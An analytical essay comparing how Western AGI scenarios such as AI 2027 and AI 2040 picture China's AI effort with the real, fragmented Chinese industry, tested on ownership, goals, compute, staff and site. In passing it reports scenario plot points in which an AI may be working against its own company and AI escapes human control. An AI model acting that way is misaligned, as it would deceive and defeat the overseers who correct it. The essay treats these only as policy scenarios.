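# China's AI effort in Western AGI scenarios and in fact: the nationalized megaproject and the real industry

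## What does it mean to nationalize an AI industry?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several Western writers have published scenarios of how it might arrive, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how AI and politics might develop. A scenario may be meant as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. The best known, AI 2027, describes China's effort as a single state-run project with its chips in a "Centralized Development Zone", and other scenarios make a similar assumption.

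China's actual AI industry differs from the nationalized megaproject in Western AGI scenarios. Its leading models come from competing firms, most of them private, which the state partly funds, regulates and can coerce. The difference matters because many proposals for avoiding an AI catastrophe depend on a deal between Washington and Beijing, and a government can keep such a deal only if it can make AI developers on its territory comply. How far Beijing could do this depends on how the industry is structured, which the word "nationalized" is too vague to describe.

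### What goes into a large model

The kind of model behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer (a firm or institute that trains its own large models) starts with roughly random weights. Its computers then run huge quantities of text, code and images through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but a large model needs so many that one ordinary computer would take thousands of years. Developers therefore link thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and run them together for weeks or months.

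The computing power used for this work, and for running the finished model, is called compute. Analysts often add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to China. In a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that it would make no economic sense for each Chinese province to train its own leading model from scratch.

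Chips and power are not enough without researchers who know how to use them. Much of what they know is secret, including which data to choose, what order to train on it in, and which settings keep a long training run from failing. A firm with better methods trains a better model on the same chips.

Some of these ingredients are much easier for a government to take control of than others. Tens of thousands of chips fill a building and draw power that a grid operator can measure. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of training methods with them. Finished weights fit on a few disks, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. In AI 2027, China narrows the American lead by stealing a set. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall these open weights once people have downloaded them.

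An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or using AI. Two countries might cap the compute that any developer may use for one training run, or halt the largest runs for a period. They would then need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement, because either country might contain a covert project, which is AI development hidden from inspectors in breach of the deal. A government that signs therefore has to restrain its own laboratories, find and stop anyone else in the country with enough chips to break the cap, and convince a suspicious foreign power that it has done so.

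### Who governs AI in China

China has no ministry of AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026, the policy analyst Matt Sheehan charts the many bodies involved in AI. Some belong to the Chinese Communist Party, some to the government and a few to both; together they make up the party-state. According to Sheehan, the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside the government bodies.

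| Body | What it does on AI |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | Xi Jinping, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party's central commissions give political direction and approval |
| State Council | China's cabinet; issued the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 for spreading AI through the economy |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release |
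| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The economic planning ministry; coordinates AI policy across ministries and has a large say over computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses of AI; sets technical standards and does much of the testing behind the CAC's rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on the long-run course of science; funds large national projects |
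| Local governments | Provinces and cities subsidise firms, build research parks and compete with one another to become AI hubs |

These bodies do not always work together. The leadership gave the NDRC its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never announced it, and Sheehan cannot tell from outside how well the coordination works. The Carnegie Endowment describes fierce competition between ministries, where the order of signatures on a major regulation signals influence and affects budgets and careers. A promise made at the top in Beijing would pass through several organisations with their own interests before it reached a data centre, whereas scenarios usually treat "the state" as a single actor.

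### Five tests

Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes over a firm's shares or assets. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats this as the extreme end of a continuum. Well before a government seizes a company, it can demand access to the company's models, decide when they may be released, or ration its compute. The essay prefers the term "state steering" for China, arguing that a government with so many ways to shape a firm's behaviour has little need to own it.

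The continuum is a better guide than the word "nationalize" alone, but it measures only how much say the state has. A megaproject also involves consolidation, the pooling of compute, staff and research secrets in one organisation, which can happen under any owner. A state could own ten laboratories that compete with one another, and a private company could buy up all its rivals without state help. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) rightly treats the number of projects as a separate strategic question.

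"Nationalized megaproject" thus bundles together at least five claims, and each calls for its own test:

1. Ownership. Who holds the shares or assets of the developers, and so has the legal right to choose their managers?
2. Research goals. Who decides what the developers train next, and for what purpose: their own managers, with an eye on customers, or officials?
3. Compute. Does one body decide who uses the country's AI chips, or does each developer buy or rent its own?
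4. Staff and secrets. Do the best researchers work in one organisation and share their methods, or in rival firms that hide them from one another?
5. Site. Does the work go on in one place, which a government can guard and an inspector can visit, or in many?

Most of them admit of degrees, and a country can pass one and fail the next.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a state megaproject in AI. The US Army Corps of Engineers took charge of it in August 1942. The federal government acquired land for the main sites through eminent domain, its legal power to take private property. Some residents had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* Yet even in this project, the government owned the main plants and laboratories but hired others to run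 them, including the chemical company DuPont and the University of California.

The Army wanted a bomb, and everyone on the Manhattan Project worked towards it. The scarce inputs were enriched uranium and plutonium, as compute would be today, and a single authority controlled their supply. The same authority held the secrets and told most workers only what their own task required. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) puts the workforce at an estimated 500,000 to 600,000 people.

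The Manhattan Project fails the single-site test. Its three main centres, in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, were thousands of kilometres apart, and the National Academies cite historians who count more than 200 sites, including universities, military bases and contractors. The physicist Niels Bohr argued in 1939 that building a bomb would require turning the whole United States into "one huge factory", and the National Park Service considers him essentially right. Forecasters who place a nationalized AI effort on a single site are therefore assuming that it would be more geographically concentrated than the Manhattan Project was.

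### A state company that went its own way

China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) fully meets the ownership test. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Organisations in China* lists both it and its competitor, China General Nuclear (CGN), as supervised by SASAC, the commission that acts as shareholder for the central government's companies. If ownership brought control, Beijing should have had little trouble deciding which reactors the two companies would build.

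The central government had a good deal of trouble getting its nuclear companies to work on one reactor design. According to Hore-Lacy's *China's new nuclear baby*, it chose an American reactor as the country's main design in early 2007 and moved CNNC's engineering support to it. CNNC paused work on its own reactor for a few years, then resumed. Meanwhile CGN, based in Shenzhen and 45% owned by the Guangdong provincial government, was developing a rival from a French model. In 2012 Beijing raised its own stake in CGN to about 82%, cut the province's to 10%, and ordered the two companies to merge their designs.

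The two companies settled on one reactor core, CNNC's, and one name, Hualong One, but each kept its own supply chain. In March 2016 they formed a joint company to market the reactor, though it still came in two different versions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Interchangeable But Not Identical*. Nuclear Engineering International also reported that the companies had kept working separately on their own designs "despite government pressure". That pressure produced the common core and brand, but it took years, even though the state owned almost all of the industry and watched it closely. The planners had wanted one product, and there were still two organisations.

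*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) found the same weakness across the state sector. In March 2010 SASAC ordered 78 central state companies whose main business was not real estate to leave that market. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many of the others had expanded their property business. SASAC also planned to merge about two dozen smaller companies into one holding company, but they resisted, and a year after its founding the holding company had acquired only one. Milhaupt and Zheng concede that their evidence is circumstantial. It also comes from before or early in Xi's rule, and Beijing might well press harder over AI than over property speculation. Still, it is enough to show that state control can't be inferred from state ownership alone.

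One of their smaller cases suggests that the state's control comes from its power as a regulator rather than from ownership. Around the start of 2013, the state-owned liquor makers Maotai and Wuliangye were punishing distributors who sold below a minimum price. The NDRC, which then policed prices, called in the executives and warned them that they were breaking competition law, and both companies gave way. The government did not go through the companies' boards, as a controlling shareholder would, and it would have handled a private firm the same way.

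### A private company that obeyed

Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is such a firm. Officials do not own it, and it has its own data centres, engineers and commercial plans, so by most of the five tests it is about as far from a state megaproject as a large Chinese company can be. Yet it could not resist the party-state's crackdown on the internet industry after 2020. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that the authorities stopped the share listing of its finance affiliate, Ant Group, at the last minute and fined Alibaba itself $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Alibaba accepted the fine. The authorities also opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing firm Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.

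Private firms were not distant from the state before that either. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms, and of eight of its ten largest internet firms, were current or former members of bodies such as the people's congresses, whose powers are largely symbolic. They read these seats as a sign of allegiance and a way to build useful connections. Events after 2020 leave little doubt that the Party would win a dispute with a firm, though the seats alone do not show this.

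In those cases, the authorities demanded that a firm stop doing something or pay for having done it. Making a firm invent is harder. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but that a laboratory under bureaucratic command might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. That would be a serious handicap in a race to AGI, but it matters much less for a limit on AI, which mainly requires developers to refrain from certain work.

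However, Alibaba and Didi were enormous and well known, so the authorities knew exactly whom to summon. A cap on training compute would also have to bind obscure developers, and perhaps a few that deliberately avoid notice. State ownership of the famous firms would do little to control those developers, but knowing where the chips are might help a lot, whoever owns the chips. A single state project would be easy for the leadership to shut down, but it might also be easy to hide, which would make the leadership's promise to limit it harder for a foreign government to believe. The question is therefore which of the five tests matter for a government's power to promise an AI limit and enforce it, and whether the scenarios' China and the real one differ on those tests.

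## What does AI 2027 say China will build?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about AI from mid-2025 to the arrival of machines far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's text in a livelier style. They and their three co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. According to the web version, the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything.

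AI 2027 is set mostly at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. In a footnote, the team explains that it thought DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all had strong AGI projects and did not want to single one out. The scenario's China therefore starts with several competing developers, much as the real country had in 2025. AI 2027 forecasts that the Chinese leadership will create the nationalized megaproject later, and gives a date for it.

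### From rival firms to one collective

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Because of American export controls, its firms rely on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with what it has but trails OpenBrain by about six months.

China's leader, whom the scenario calls only the General Secretary, has until then avoided a big push on AI. He wants China to focus on manufacturing and distrusts software companies, although his government has been trying hard to speed up its chip industry. When hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, he commits fully to the push and "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research".

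The merger takes about a year. At first the companies share only ideas, because each is still finishing its existing work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing work among their data centres. One campus might run the long first phase of a new model's training, while a second produces artificial training data and a third tests new methods. Eventually all the best researchers belong to a single collective under DeepCent's leadership and pool their methods, data and compute.

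Meanwhile, the state sets up the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant, which the scenario describes as the largest in the world. The zone houses a new data centre for DeepCent, as well as guarded offices and living quarters where the researchers will eventually move. It has enough power to run the largest single-site cluster in the world, but China needs at least another year to get enough chips to use that power. One or two American companies still have bigger clusters spread over several sites.

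In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because the CDZ has already cut its connections to outside networks (airgapping) and isolated its departments from one another. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August and three months behind by November, when the General Secretary asks for a treaty to pause AI development and the president refuses.

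AI 2027 uses the word "nationalization" for all this, but it describes consolidation in detail, and nobody in these chapters buys or seizes a share in DeepCent or any other firm. In August 2027, China's effort comes close to a true megaproject by the tests for compute, staff and site, and a national leader has set its purpose. The scenario leaves unclear who legally owns the collective, and the plot does not depend on it.

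### The figures, and what they imply

AI 2027 gives most of its figures for China in footnotes. The table collects them. Figures in italics are calculated from the scenario's percentages. For example, if 2 million H100-equivalents are 40% of China's compute, China's total is 5 million.

| Date in the story | All of China | In the CDZ | Working for DeepCent's collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world's compute | Power capacity ready; over 80% of new chips go there | Almost 50%, or *nearly 1.5 million* |
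| February 2027 | *5 million* | 2 million (40%), drawing 2 gigawatts | No figure |
| August 2027 | *About 8.3 million*, 10% of the world's compute | 5 million (60%), drawing 4 gigawatts | *75%, or about 6.3 million* |

A chart in the web version of *AI 2027* carries the CDZ's share on to about 70% by the end of 2027.

In AI 2027, China's compute nearly triples in fourteen months, but its share of the world total falls from 12% to 10% because compute elsewhere grows faster. The collective's compute grows about fourfold over the same period, mostly because the national supply grows. If the collective had kept to half of the national total, it would have had about 4.2 million H100-equivalents in August 2027. Continuing consolidation gives it about 50% more than that.

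In AI 2027, China adds a mixture of chips worth 1.5 million H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Just over half of that capacity comes from 2 million Huawei 910C chips. About a million weaker chips, imported legally, supply another 250,000 H100-equivalents, and about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s, which are much more powerful, supply the remaining 450,000. DeepCent has to make these different chips work together, and AI 2027 counts that among its handicaps.

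AI 2027's chip figures are slightly inconsistent. China's total grows by 2 million between mid-2026 and February 2027. If 80 to 90% of the new chips went to Tianwan, the site would have received 1.6 to 1.8 million, not the 2 million in the footnote. AI 2027 seems to count all the chips China acquired from early 2026, some months before the CDZ exists. In the main text, "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent in August, but the footnote's figures add up to 75%. Both discrepancies are small for a story full of guesses, but the second makes it unclear how complete the consolidation is.

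By the footnote's figures, a quarter of China's compute is still outside the collective in August 2027, after a determined leader has spent a year trying to bring it in. That is about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole country had in mid-2025. The total outside the Tianwan site, including the chips that DeepCent uses elsewhere for less sensitive work, is 3.3 million.

Another footnote in AI 2027 explains why the state cannot just take all of China's compute. Much of it is busy running the economy, especially systems that recommend videos and posts online, and much of it sits in small, scattered clusters. Companies had also placed large orders for new chips for other purposes, and some of them "don't want to contribute 100% of their compute to the national AI effort". The state gradually overcomes their resistance, and by the end of 2026 it directs more than 90% of new chips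 to the CDZ. So even in the best-known story of a nationalized Chinese project, some firms hold back compute, at least for a while. AI 2027 gives a different reason why some compute remains outside in August 2027. The chips are at sites without hardened security, and China fears American cyberattacks on them.

### What the merger does for China

A developer can train only on chips it controls. If four Chinese firms had split the country's 10% of world compute equally in August 2027, each would have had 2.5%, an eighth of OpenBrain's 20%. One organisation with all of those chips would have had half as much compute as OpenBrain. The firms also stop hiding their methods from one another, so they no longer waste compute rediscovering what a rival already knows.

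All American companies together have 70% of the world's compute at that point. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the Chinese side's "only advantage is centralization". That advantage is modest, and the state megaproject does not let China catch up. DeepCent is still advancing at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. AI systems speed up research tenfold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain. The lead shrinks from six months to two largely because of espionage, first the theft of Agent-2 and then a spy's reports on the design of its successors. Once China loses its last spy at OpenBrain, the gap begins to widen again, although more of China's compute is in the collective than ever.

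The merger does more for security. A large model can be trained across several sites. OpenBrain's computers are on campuses across the United States, linked by fibre-optic cables that let them work almost as if they were side by side. After the theft of Agent-2, the most reliable defence would be to close every fast connection out of the data centres. But centres training the same model have to exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain leaves those links open and relies on encryption and closer monitoring. DeepCent can cut the CDZ off from the outside because most of what it needs is inside. This is the scenario's best technical argument for putting so much in one place, and it depends on both sides fearing sabotage and theft.

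In August 2027 the US president asks the Pentagon to plan "kinetic attacks", meaning bombs or missiles, on Chinese data centres. If Tianwan were destroyed, China would lose 60% of its compute and any researchers who had moved there. The CDZ is thus a single point of failure, unlike OpenBrain's campuses. Its position beside a working nuclear plant might protect it somewhat, since few presidents would want to bomb near reactors, but it would be strange for Chinese planners to rely on that.

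### The American president has to bargain

American officials also consider nationalization. In February 2027, before the theft, a staffer sends the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization of OpenBrain. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. After the theft, he adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

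By August the White House has a contingency plan to merge the American projects if China threatens the country's lead. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to take data centres from OpenBrain's trailing rivals and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%, a gain three times as large as China's entire share. The United States therefore stands to gain far more compute from a merger than China could, but it has less need of one because OpenBrain is already ahead.

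AI 2027 concedes in a footnote to the plan that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the heads of those companies resisted, and suggests that the government could perhaps buy them off by bringing them into the project. In October, after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests from employees.

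AI 2027 has no such scenes in China. The General Secretary decides, and within about a year the rivals have merged. Apart from a footnote about firms that want to keep some of their compute, the chapters on 2026 and 2027 describe no founder who bargains for a post in the new collective, no ministries that argue over which of them will run it, and no researcher who refuses to move to a guarded compound beside a nuclear plant.

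Some of this contrast is fair. An American company of Alibaba's size would probably have gone to court over the fine Alibaba accepted. But paying a fine is much easier than handing a competitor one's best people and most valuable secrets, as the scenario's firms have to do. A closer precedent is perhaps the Hualong One reactor, which still came in two versions four years after Beijing ordered its state-owned makers to merge their designs. A leader who believed the country's survival was at stake would push much harder, but a year still looks fast. The scenario would be more convincing if its Chinese firms had some of the bargaining power its American firms have.

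### Why would the General Secretary do it?

The speed of the merger is easier to accept than the decision to begin it. The General Secretary has to believe that AGI matters enough for a big push, that China is behind, and that a merger would help it catch up. DeepCent trails by six months when he decides, and officials who see Chinese firms release one capable model after another may barely notice a gap of that size. It is also far from obvious that a merger would help. The gap may be smaller than the one between a well-run laboratory and a badly run one, in which case a clumsy merger could set China back by more than six months.

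A light-touch nationalization would avoid much of this danger. The state could require the firms to use one another's models and methods but leave their managers and staff in place. The first months of the merger in the scenario look rather like that, and they would be well within the powers of a government that already regulates these firms closely. The later stages go much further, with one organisation, one main site and researchers who live under guard. The light-touch version may be more believable, but it is also much less of a megaproject. Several firms would survive, each with its own engineers and copies of the weights, and an order to stop would have to reach all of them. A light-touch merger also might not speed up research, because it would remove some duplicated work but take away much of the firms' reason to outdo one another.

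The dates are also uncertain. In a November 2025 note, the web version of *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI in the team's forecasts, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. It also calls the forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. That period includes the General Secretary's change of mind in mid-2026, but the grounding consists largely of trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. Nobody can use a compute trend to predict when a politician will change his mind about software companies. His decision is therefore a much weaker prediction than the figures around it, although events can already confirm or refute it.

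The other large gap in AI 2027 is its treatment of open weights. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models. A secret national project would presumably have to end this practice, because otherwise OpenBrain could download its models. The scenario does not explain why Chinese developers publish weights, so it gives the reader little help in judging when they would stop.

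China has several possible reasons to keep publishing model weights. Free models that are nearly as good as the best reduce the profits Western companies can expect, which may discourage investors from funding Western data centres. If national power comes from combining AI with industry, China's many factories mean it gains when AI spreads everywhere. Publishing also helps Beijing present itself as generous while Washington restricts chip exports. For the firms, open weights help attract researchers and prove to doubtful investors that a model is their own work, which a chatbot on a website cannot do.

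Most of these reasons apply to a country that is behind. They would weaken if China's leaders came to think it was winning, because publishing would then give away its lead. They might weaken sooner if models became good enough to help terrorists make biological weapons, or if the Party began to fear what freely available AI would do to Chinese society. The secrecy in the scenario is therefore quite possible. But DeepCent never takes the lead up to autumn 2027, so the most natural reason to stop publishing is absent. The other reasons would need an argument, which AI 2027 doesn't give.

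### DeepCent in the Chinese-language press

Chinese readers soon heard about the scenario, but the coverage often left out DeepCent. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, most of them from the first few days after publication in April 2025. The most prominent was an article on Sina Finance, a financial news platform, and The Paper, a news site. Its timeline runs from the "world's most expensive AI" in late 2025 to the last months of human control in December 2027, and leaves out every entry about China. A post on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, joking that China had surely woken ahead of schedule, but dropped the rivalry between OpenBrain and DeepCent. A video site carried an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that stopped before the parts on the race with China and nationalization.

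Smaller outlets wrote more freely about China's role in the scenario. One blogger described the merger of China's AI research and the theft of the American model weights, though he referred to China by a nickname. He also wrongly wrote that DeepCent was founded in mid-2026. In the scenario, it is an existing firm around which the state gathers the others. Another writer told nearly the whole story, including the parts about Taiwan, but labeled it science fiction. The post had 24 views after two weeks. A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views, and many users complained that the scenario cast China as the villain.

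The study suggests that a change in such censorship could be an early sign that Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a matter of national security. There was little sign of this in April 2025, when the scenario's website was accessible in China without special software, even though one of its endings includes protests against the government. The study attributes most of the cuts to self-censorship by cautious writers, but it could not rule out instructions from editors or officials. A Chinese writer would also have good reason to leave out a story of espionage and revolt whatever the leadership thought about AGI, so the omission of DeepCent is poor evidence about Beijing's plans either way.

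## How do other Western scenarios picture China's AI effort?

Western authors often write about China as a single actor, but few describe a single Chinese project. In their scenarios, "China", "the CCP" or Xi Jinping falls behind, becomes alarmed and races, but the reader learns little about who would own the laboratories, whose chips they would use or where the researchers would live. AI 2027 is unusual in answering most of those questions. The next scenario by the same authors answers them quite differently.

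### The same team, with several Chinese developers

The AI Futures Project, the American non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* fifteen months later, in July 2026. It offers the new scenario mainly as a recommendation to American policymakers, which it calls Plan A. The authors think it unlikely that anyone will follow the plan. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that five of them put the chance at between 3 and 15%.

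In Plan A, an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese officials have been worrying about unrest, lost jobs and AI that escapes human control. They also fear what the United States might do to China if it built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, first. The two governments pause new training runs, inspect each other's data centres, and then let AI advance slowly until 2040.

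In the Plan A scenario, China's AI developers remain separate companies. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, names Alibaba and DeepSeek alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that keep training and selling models. The governments set a ceiling on the models' capabilities and raise it together. Developers have to publish their research, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

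The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length an episode that illustrates the scenario's chain of command. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. China's regulators see no great danger, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The two leaders leave the details to the regulators.

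This China has a company, regulators with their own opinion and a leader who overrules them, which is much closer to the real country than DeepCent's collective. But the scenario gives these actors little chance to obstruct one another. The company drops out of the passage once Xi has agreed, though it might have lobbied against the ban, moved the work abroad or carried on quietly. The regulators would also have to police research they had just called harmless.

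In Astral Codex Ten's account, the United States and China also give orders to chip makers. They "simply tell these companies and factories" to supply only licensed customers. This is fairly believable for new chips, because very few firms can design or make them. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, so Beijing would have two obvious firms to instruct. It would have to deal with many more to control everyone who already owns chips.

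### What changed from AI 2027

AI 2040's China differs from AI 2027's on nearly every test. Separate companies choose their own research below the ceiling, and they publish methods that DeepCent would have kept secret. Their chips are in many monitored data centres rather than in the guarded zone at Tianwan. China builds its new data centres in Canada so that, if the deal collapsed, the United States could seize them and China would destroy the chips first.

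*AI 2040* still includes the merged China of *AI 2027* in at least one world without a deal. Hamamoto reports that the authors name two differences between the scenarios: AI research becomes fully automatic in 2030 by default instead of 2027, and governments decide differently because the new scenario is a recommendation. Plan A aims to spread AI among many companies, which a merger would prevent. *AI 2040* also sketches worse courses that Washington might take. In Plan C, the leading American laboratory uses some of its lead to work on safety, and the authors refer readers to one of *AI 2027*'s endings for what happens next.

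Alexander explains that the authors assumed America would act wisely but required every other country to behave believably. They evidently found it believable, not just desirable, that an alarmed Chinese leadership would keep its companies separate and regulate them.

A single state project reappears in AI 2040 in a side story about cheating, which Daniel Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert project underneath a hydroelectric power station. The team worked out how much power the project would need and how the Party would bring smuggled chips there. This single, secret site under Party command is the closest equivalent in AI 2040 to the Centralized Development Zone.

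Kokotajlo does not describe a parallel case in which a Chinese company cheats against Beijing's wishes, but his discussion of smuggling comes close. Chips smuggled into China may leave no record that the government can use, so that "not even China knows where their chips are". Beijing might then sincerely want a deal but be unable to account for its chips, and Washington might assume that it had hidden them in a secret project. The scenario literature rarely shows the Chinese state meaning to comply but lacking the knowledge to prove it.

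The most complete merger in *AI 2040* takes place in the United States under Plan B. The United States sabotages China's effort, and the president gains ultimate control of one project that combines the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American laboratories. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that *AI 2040* ignored a government takeover of the AI companies. Plan B includes one, but the complaint has some force against Plan A. The reader argued that leaders who believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with a rival would hardly leave it in private hands. But those leaders could equally well regulate the companies more strictly, as both governments do in Plan A, and they could start sooner because they would not have to take the companies over first.

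### One word for a whole country

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a national AGI race. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to step in by 2027 or 2028 with a programme he calls "The Project". He discusses what form it might take and suggests that the laboratories could work for the state much as defence contractors do. In his simpler account of China, once the Party grasps what AGI means, it builds power stations and data centres at great speed and steals American algorithms and model weights. His argument assumes that the Party can mobilise the country, but it doesn't depend on how Chinese firms are organised.

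*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats states as the main actors. It proposes deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and in the last resort with strikes on data centres. Who owns a data centre matters little to an attacker, but it affects how easily Beijing could prevent an attack by halting the project itself. If a private firm were running the project, Beijing would have to notice the work, accept that it was provocative and stop the firm in time. Beijing would not have to intervene in a firm if the project were its own, although it might be more reluctant to stop it.

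Other works reduce the country to its ruling party in passing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which weighs the case for an American national project, describes the goal as a lasting advantage over "the CCP". It warns that Chinese factories make key components for American data centres and that many of these could be compromised. In Gwern, in *Winning Arms Races* → 

an essay that asks what a country would gain by reaching AGI first, Xi sees an American AGI, realises his mistake and declares a national emergency, and the Party starts racing. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* discusses how AI companies make their money, but it is "China" that finds itself fifteen years behind in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, and "wakes up".

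That phrase, or something like it, recurs in this literature. It suggests a sleeper with one mind, who needs only to notice the danger in order to act. In a country with several ministries, dozens of cities and many rival firms, some of them could notice the danger while others ignore it.

The American developer Anthropic gives Chinese laboratories a larger part in a post with two scenarios for 2028, where several of them do much of the competing themselves. Anthropic attributes their strong models to talent, loopholes in export controls and the large-scale extraction of knowledge from American models.

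Companies also matter in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It warns that power may concentrate among those who control the AI supply chain, including developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. This allows for firms with more independent power than a scenario of two competing governments does.

The table compares the works whose arguments bear most directly on the five tests. A dash means the work's argument does not depend on that point.

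| Work | Ownership | Research goals | Compute | Staff and secrets | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Unclear | National leader | Mostly pooled under DeepCent | One collective | One main site |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Existing companies | Companies, below a ceiling set by governments | Licensed data centres | Separate companies that publish their methods | Many, some abroad |
| AI 2040, covert project | The Party | The Party | Smuggled chips, gathered in secret | Hidden from inspectors | One, under a power station |
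| Situational Awareness | – | The Party | National building programme | Partly stolen from American laboratories | – |
| Superintelligence Strategy | – | The state | Chips that governments should track | – | Any large data centre is a possible target |
| Gwern | – | Xi and the Party, after an American AGI | – | – | – |

The scenarios agree most about who sets the goal. On the rest, they differ or give little detail. Only AI 2027 and the covert project in AI 2040 combine central command with a main site. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenarios are not independent. One team wrote both AI 2027 and AI 2040, and CFG took informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

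### Is China racing at all?

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, leave open whether Beijing has chosen to race. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that debates about AI often rest on hidden assumptions about three questions: whether progress leads to superintelligence or remains uneven, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the technological frontier or prioritizing diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they want a strategy that allows for more than one.

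The third question bears directly on industrial structure. A government that wanted to reach AGI first might gather scarce chips and researchers in one place, while one that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would have good reason to leave many developers competing on price and adapting models for different customers. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan is about spreading the use of AI, though a country can pursue both aims at once.

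In their question, Sullivan and Feldman still treat China as a single decision-maker. But the leadership could favour diffusion while a private developer raced towards AGI with its own money, or call for a race while most firms kept pursuing customers. Such mismatches matter at least as much as the official choice for forecasting what Beijing could enforce.

### Who plays China in a wargame?

A tabletop exercise has to specify its actors, because someone must play each one. Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was given firmer rules in 2019, simulates a race to build radically transformative AI. Its actors include both states, chiefly the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Separating the Chinese government from Baidu is a significant improvement on a single Chinese player, because the person playing Baidu can have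 different aims from the government's, and the government then has to persuade or compel the company.

One company is still a small sample of Chinese industry. A team playing Baidu cannot show what would happen if Beijing reached an understanding with the largest firm and a lesser-known firm ignored it. Two Chinese teams also would not reproduce the rivalry between ministries that a real order would have to overcome.

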